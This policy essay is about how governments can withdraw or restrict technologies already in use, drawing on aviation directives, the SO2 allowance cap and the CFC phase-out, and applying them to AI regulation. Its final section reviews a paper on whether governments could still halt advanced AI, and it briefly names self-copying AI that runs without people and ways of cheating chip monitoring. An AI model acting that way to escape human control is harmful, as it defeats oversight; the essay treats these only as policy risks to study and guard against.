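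The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill's definitions cover systems already in use. Reason opposes most regulation of this kind, but its objection is worth taking seriously. A ban on systems that don't exist yet would not disrupt any users. But if existing models already have one of the listed traits, the bill would require the withdrawal of products that hundreds of millions of people use, and it would face the kind of resistance that kept saccharin on the market.

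Before a vote, the sponsors could have independent testers check the most widely used models against each definition. If a model met one, Congress could decide openly whether to raise the threshold, set a withdrawal date or exempt what is already in use. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would mainly affect research inside AI companies, so many fewer users would have a reason to oppose it.

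### Steps in an orderly removal

Suppose a regulator decides to withdraw the triage tool, a hosted system, from 50 hospitals. Under the timetable below, each hospital has about 60 days to retrain its nurses, as in the earlier example.

| When | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Before the order | The regulator confirms that hospitals have a safe alternative |
| Week 0 | The regulator notifies the provider and every hospital; the provider stops taking new customers |
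| Weeks 1 to 9 | Hospitals export their data and retrain nurses |
| Weeks 6 to 9 | The provider switches the tool off for an hour, then a shift, then a day |
| Weeks 10 to 12 | The provider shuts the tool down, starting with ten hospitals |
| Weeks 12 to 16 | The provider keeps a copy in reserve while the regulator checks the results |

The first step is to find a substitute, because the lack of one did the most to defeat the saccharin ban. Here the substitute is a trained nurse, since it doesn't have to be another AI tool. If the regulator expects hospitals to buy a rival product, it should check that the rival meets the same standard and can serve 50 new customers at once.

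Notice should go directly to each hospital. If the order had to pass through a health ministry and regional offices, as the Pentagon's passed through the Air Force and its laboratory, more than half of the time to comply could pass before anyone in an emergency department heard of it. The notice should also state what would change the date. Otherwise some hospitals will wait, as the federal information officer did, hoping that the order will be withdrawn.

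Besides patient records, hospitals need to export their settings, their corrections to the tool's suggestions and their notes on its usual mistakes, which would help them set up and test a replacement. The TikTok law similarly required the company to give users their account data, including posts, photos and videos, on request before a ban took effect.

The short outages in weeks 6 to 9 are meant to find uses that nobody reported. Software companies call them brownouts, and GitHub ran some in 2021 before it stopped accepting account passwords from programs that connect to it. If the software that assigns beds stops working during a one-hour outage, the hospital learns that the software relied on the triage score and still has weeks to fix the problem. Nurses should be on hand to take over during each outage, and the provider should avoid the busiest hours.

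Starting with ten hospitals limits the damage if the plan is wrong. The ten should include a few that are likely to struggle, such as small departments with many new staff, because the regulator would learn little about the rest from ten well-prepared hospitals. Users who depend on the system may also need money or extra staff. The regulator could lend experienced triage nurses to the weakest hospitals for the first two weeks. It could also ask every hospital to have a second person check a sample of decisions until staff know what mistakes to expect.

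The timetable is too slow for a tool that is doing serious harm. Each extra week makes sense only if leaving the tool on does less harm than switching it off before hospitals are ready. If the tool starts missing heart attacks, for example, the regulator should suspend it the same day and send hospitals help afterwards.

It is fairly easy to verify that a hosted tool is out of use, because the provider's logs show whether any hospital is still sending requests. The Pentagon had to rely more on reports that contractors filed through an online form. The provider's logs won't show whether nurses have started pasting patients' notes into a public chatbot instead, so the regulator should visit some hospitals, preferably during a night shift, and watch how staff sort patients. The provider should give up its reserve copy only after those visits.

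## Keeping later action possible

Some late rules have changed products in wide use without a public revolt. Aviation authorities issue orders several times a week to change aircraft already in service. In 1990 the United States capped sulphur emissions from the old coal plants it had exempted in the 1970s. Between 1987 and 2010, almost every country stopped making CFCs, the chemicals that cooled most of the world's refrigerators. These cases suggest what a legislature can put in place early so that it or its successors can still act later.

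### Aircraft that are already flying

On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly lost altitude. It made an emergency landing in Tampa, and several people went to hospital, according to Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, traced the weakness to a software update. About 6,000 jets, more than half of all A320-family aircraft, needed a fix.

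On 28 November, 29 days after the incident, Airbus (2025) asked airlines to take immediate action. European and American authorities issued emergency orders the same day. Airlines had to fix each affected aircraft before it carried passengers again, and about two-thirds of the jets needed only the previous version of the software. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 American aircraft might need work, at three hours' labour or $255 each. That estimate leaves out parts and the cost of cancelled flights. (The FAA is the US Federal Aviation Administration.)

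The legal instrument is an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, part of the online code of US federal regulations, the FAA issues one when it finds such a condition in an aircraft and thinks others of the same design are likely to have it. According to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the company that holds the design approval must report defects and develop the correction. Owners must carry it out, and they break the law each time they fly without it. Emergency orders go straight to registered owners and take effect on arrival.

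A directive still applies to a modified aircraft, but the owner may propose another remedy that is safe enough. The FAA issues more than 300 directives a year, according to its *Aircraft Certification by the Numbers*. In an older audit, inspectors found that airlines had complied in 98% of more than 5,600 cases, according to AviationPros' *FAA announces results of compliance audits, updates safety commitments*.

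Some directives deal with problems that appear only after years of use. In May 2026 the Federal Register (2026) published one about A320-family rudders, which can become too heavy after repeated repainting and repairs. U.S. airlines must investigate abnormal vibration and report the results to Airbus within 30 days. The FAA estimated that the required checks would cost $425 for each of 1,996 aircraft.

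All of this depends on someone being responsible for the design. If the company responsible goes out of business, its aircraft become "orphans". EASA's *Specific Airworthiness Specifications* says that orphans can't hold an ordinary certificate of airworthiness and may fly only under a restricted certificate or a permit. But another EASA page says that aircraft orphaned in future may not be operated at all.

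Later action also depends on an accurate register. American aircraft owners were supposed to report sales, scrapping and changes of address, but many didn't. By 2010 about a third of the FAA's 357,000 aircraft records were wrong. The FAA's *About Aircraft Registration Renewal* describes how the agency then made registrations expire after three years unless the owner renewed them for $5. (The term is now seven years.) By December 2012 the register had shrunk by about 17,000 aircraft, and Flying's *50,000 U.S. Airplanes Disappear* predicted that it would shrink by about 15% in total.

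### Old coal plants under a cap

The 1990 law kept the coal plants' exemption from New Source Review but added a separate emissions limit for old and new plants alike. According to *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012), from 1995 the 263 dirtiest coal units had to hold one allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. From 2000 the system covered about 3,200 units, with a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half of what power plants emitted in 1980.

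The government gave the allowances away, mostly in proportion to the fuel each plant had burned in the mid-1980s. Owners could sell allowances they didn't need or save them for later. Suppose two plants each emit 10,000 tons and get 5,000 allowances. The first can cut emissions for $150 a ton and the second for $500. If each cuts 5,000 tons, together they spend $3.25 million. If the first cuts 8,000 tons and sells its 3,000 spare allowances to the second, which cuts only 2,000, together they spend $2.2 million for the same reduction. At a price of $300 an allowance, both plants save money.

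Power plants' emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though coal plants generated 25% more electricity. Nearly every owner complied. Each plant had to measure its emissions continuously, and owners had to pay $2,000 for each ton they emitted without an allowance. Choices (2005), an economics magazine, puts that penalty at more than ten times the cost of avoiding a ton of emissions.

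Trading was only partly responsible for the early reductions. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of them to railway deregulation, which had made it much cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana. Owners of old plants could therefore comply without rebuilding them. More than half of the first 263 units complied mainly by switching or blending coal, and only about a tenth installed scrubbers.

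The law's main weakness was that the EPA had no power to lower the cap when new evidence justified it. Congress had wanted to protect lakes and forests from acid rain, but scientists later found that more than 95% of the programme's benefits came from better human health, because sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that people inhale. This justified a much lower cap, but a bill to set one died in 2005. The EPA then issued a rule under another part of the Clean Air Act to get the same result, and a court struck it down in 2008. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in a day, and by 2012 it was 56 cents.

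Emissions kept falling under other rules and as plants closed. They reached 0.60 million tons in 2024, according to EPA's *Power Plant Data Highlights 2024* (2025). *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly, 2026) reported that coal plants' emissions rose by 18% in 2025. The EPA had stopped publishing its regular spreadsheet for individual plants, but the plants' monitors were still sending in data, so reporters could extract the figures from an agency database with a former employee's help.

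### The phase-out of CFCs

In the mid-1980s manufacturers made about a million tonnes of CFCs a year for refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

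The treaty restricted CFC production and trade but left existing equipment alone. A family could keep its refrigerator, and a mechanic could refill it with recycled CFCs. Most owners switched only when their old machine wore out, so few had reason to protest.

The first targets were modest, but governments tightened them twice in five years:

| Year of decision | Target for richer countries |
| --- | --- |
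| 1987 | Half of the 1986 level by 1998 |
| 1990 | No production by 2000 |
| 1992 | No production from 1996 |

They could move this fast because the treaty lets a two-thirds majority bring forward the dates for chemicals it already covers. The new dates bind every member without another round of ratification.

Poorer countries had more time. They had to freeze their CFC use in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. A fund paid the extra costs of converting their factories, and richer countries have put more than $4 billion into it since 1991. Members also couldn't trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join.

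Manufacturers developed substitutes for CFCs quickly once they knew a market was coming. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. Asthma inhalers took longer, so governments exempted them year by year, and American pharmacies sold the most common CFC inhaler until the end of 2008. Some substitutes, called HFCs, don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

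Countries reported that CFC production had practically ended by 2010. In 2018, scientists who sample the air at remote stations found that emissions of one CFC, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, which nobody could have learned from the official reports. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery.

The treaty came too late to prevent extensive damage. Scientists do not expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 state until around 2066.

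### Conditions for late action

Seven conditions seem to have helped in at least one of these cases. Each was missing in another case where late action went badly:

| Condition | Where it helped | Where it was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A responsible party | Airbus had to produce the A320 fix | Small e-cigarette importers could change a brand name within weeks |
| A register | The FAA sent emergency orders straight to owners | The Air Force had to ask contractors where they used Claude |
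| Power to reopen approvals | Treaty members brought the CFC dates forward | The EPA couldn't lower the sulphur cap |
| Approvals that expire | Renewal removed dead entries from the aircraft register | Donnatal is still on sale under a review that dates from 1975 |
| A substitute | Plants could burn low-sulphur coal | Diabetics had nothing to replace saccharin |
| Compensation for losers | Utilities got free allowances, and poorer countries got money | Charity shops bore heavy losses under the lead law, which Congress then relaxed |
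| Continuing data | Air samples revealed illegal CFC-11 | The EPA had test results for few of the 62,000 old chemicals |

This table is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the three successes were chosen for having succeeded, and a different choice of failures could have produced a different list of conditions. Even the successes share only four of the seven conditions: a responsible party, a way to find that party, an available remedy and continuing data. Each of the others was missing in at least one case. Airlines pay for their own repairs, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design has no expiry date, and sulphur emissions fell although the EPA couldn't lower the cap.

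The conditions don't guarantee success either. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA had a responsible manufacturer, a register of aircraft and full power to ground the fleet. Nine days later it issued an emergency directive that only told pilots how to handle the fault. A second MAX crashed the following March, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The EU's medical devices had responsible manufacturers and certificates that expired, yet legislators had to postpone the deadline because there weren't enough reviewers.

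A government determined to act will tend to build a register and pay off opponents, so these conditions may also be signs of political will more than causes of success. A fairer test would list every late rule in some field before anyone looked at the results, then compare the rules that had each condition with those that didn't. Until someone does this, the conditions are best treated as low-cost precautions that would be hard to do without.

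### Building the conditions into AI law

Parts of several recent laws already create these conditions for AI, though legislators wrote some of those laws with other technologies in mind.

**Incident reports** provide ongoing data. Under a California law in force since January 2026, developers of the most powerful models have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's law will allow 72 hours from 2027. The EU's AI Act requires similar reports from providers of the most powerful general-purpose models and will later require them for high-risk systems.

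The state laws focus on catastrophic dangers, so they wouldn't require a hospital to report that its triage tool had missed heart attacks. On a literal reading of Article 111, the provider of an exempt hiring tool in Europe wouldn't have to report anything either. Regulators would then know least about the oldest systems. Reporting takes little time when the form is simple. The FAA allows about an hour for each rudder report, though an AI failure would usually take longer to explain, and agency staff would also need time to read the reports.

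**Expiring authorisations** exist in the AI Act, but few systems will need them. A certificate from an outside assessor lasts at most four years for an Annex III use and five for a product. Most Annex III providers, however, will assess themselves, so they will have no certificate to expire. Renewal also takes a lot of staff time if it means a full review. With 1,000 systems and a four-year term, a regulator would need 63 reviewers to handle 250 renewals a year, at the earlier rate of four reviews each.

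Aviation offers a less burdensome approach, in which the registration expires. An AI provider could confirm once a year that its system is still in use, which model it runs on and who is responsible for it. If the provider didn't confirm, the authorisation would lapse. The regulator could save full reviews for systems whose details had changed. The registration could also name who would take over if the provider went bankrupt, which would reduce the number of orphaned AI systems, though registration wouldn't help with open-weight models.

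**Portability**, the ability of customers to move to another provider, makes substitutes usable. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud services to let customers leave with at most two months' notice and normally a 30-day transition. Switching fees must end in January 2027. The act probably covers many hosted AI services. In the United States, an April 2025 White House memorandum on buying AI directs federal agencies to seek contract terms that protect them from being locked in to one supplier.

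Such rules let the insurer take its data elsewhere, but they can't make another model handle claims in the same way. For that, the insurer would need a second model and a set of test claims to check it with after every update. It could always route 5% of its claims to the second model, which would show whether the fallback works. The insurer would have to pay for a second contract and a second set of tests, and the fallback wouldn't help if the same rule removed both models.

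**Retained manual capacity** is for cases where no other model is available. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off, yet find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Independent fallback systems, human expertise and tested changeover procedures make interruptions less disruptive. A European law on financial firms' technology, in force since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to make and test plans for leaving services that support critical functions, but it doesn't require them to keep people who can do the work by hand.

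The earlier hospital figures allow a rough estimate of the staff time needed. If the emergency department switched off its triage tool one day a month, the extra two minutes for each of 200 patients would add about 80 hours of nursing a year. A second nurse would have to watch the tool's suggestions around the clock on those 12 days to catch dangerous mistakes, which adds 288 hours. The total is about a fifth of one full-time nurse's hours. If ten nurses did triage on each of those days, all 40 would get three unaided shifts a year, though nobody knows whether that is enough to keep their skills.

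Duties that apply to each new version of a system keep its provider responsible after an update. California requires large developers to publish a safety report with each new frontier model or substantially modified version. The European Commission's broad definition of a general-purpose model has a similar effect, but the EU's exemption for existing high-risk systems gives vendors a reason to leave faults unfixed, because significant design changes end the exemption.

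Legislators could avoid this by attaching the basic duties, such as logging and incident reports, to the service regardless of which version it runs. A provider that updates its model every month would then have to keep 12 sets of records a year, and some useful updates would be delayed. The A320 case suggests also requiring providers to keep the previous version ready for a few months. Storing it is cheap, but the regulator would have to check that the old version doesn't have a worse fault.

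### Whether governments could still restrain advanced AI

These measures help a government change products in use. Barnett (2026) asks in *The Closing Window* whether governments could still stop the development of more advanced AI if they came to see it as an unacceptable risk. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt.

The paper starts from a plan for restraint in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict some research and check one another's compliance. The plan concentrates on training because that is the easiest stage to control. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer can't prove that it has deleted every copy, since ordinary training leaves copies on many machines.

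Barnett then rates 15 developments that could defeat the plan by how hard they would be to reverse:

| Rating | Developments |
| --- | --- |
| Reversible | AI companies' influence; ways to cheat chip monitoring; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |
| Difficult to reverse | Society's dependence on AI; untracked chips; chip production in many places; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; geopolitical change |
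| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI; the development or release of catastrophically dangerous models; the release of AI that can run and copy itself without people |

Efficient training methods are in the last group because nobody can take them back once researchers know them. Barnett cites estimates of how much the computing needed to reach a given ability falls each year, ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, a training run of the same length would take about 1,200 chips in four years at the lower rate. At the higher rate, it would take fewer than 30 chips in two years, and inspectors could not find every set of chips that small.

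Barnett is more optimistic about reversing company influence than Callander, in whose account an industry's growing power can permanently block a rule. But even reversible influence can do lasting damage, because in Barnett's analysis it worsens society's dependence on AI, which is harder to undo.

Barnett recommends five steps that stop well short of a halt:

- track existing AI chips, including through location devices built into new ones;
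- keep chip production concentrated in a few places;
- develop ways to monitor what chips are doing;
- make developers report their models' capabilities and incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns;
- begin talks between the United States and China, for example by exchanging information about data centres.

There is no clear point of no return for any of the 15 developments, so Barnett advises governments to act before they see a warning. This advice is the easiest part of the argument to attack, because it applies equally well in every year and so gives governments no way to judge when early action would be premature. Barnett describes the present cost of the five steps as relatively small but doesn't estimate it. The ratings are also one researcher's judgement, and the paper gives no method for others to check them.

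Some of the steps may also work against each other. To keep chips easy to track, Barnett would restrict small buyers' direct purchases and have them rent computing from large cloud companies. That would strengthen some of the firms that Barnett expects to lobby against restraint. Always-on tracking devices would give governments a new means of surveillance and could push other countries to make their own chips. An early regime could also target the wrong thing. Barnett concedes that a new kind of AI that needs far less computing could make limits on training obsolete.

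The case for early action is strongest for reporting on capabilities and incidents, because a government would need that information under almost any later policy, including a decision to do nothing. It is weaker for restrictions on who may buy or make chips, which burden people immediately and help only if governments later agree on restraint.

Barnett would also ideally let people keep using existing AI models under a halt, to reduce the economic cost and public opposition. This exemption would make a strict rule for new products politically possible, as the coal exemption was meant to do. It works only while the existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. Once a catastrophically dangerous model is in use, a government would have to monitor or withdraw it, so the cut-off date has to come before such a model is released.
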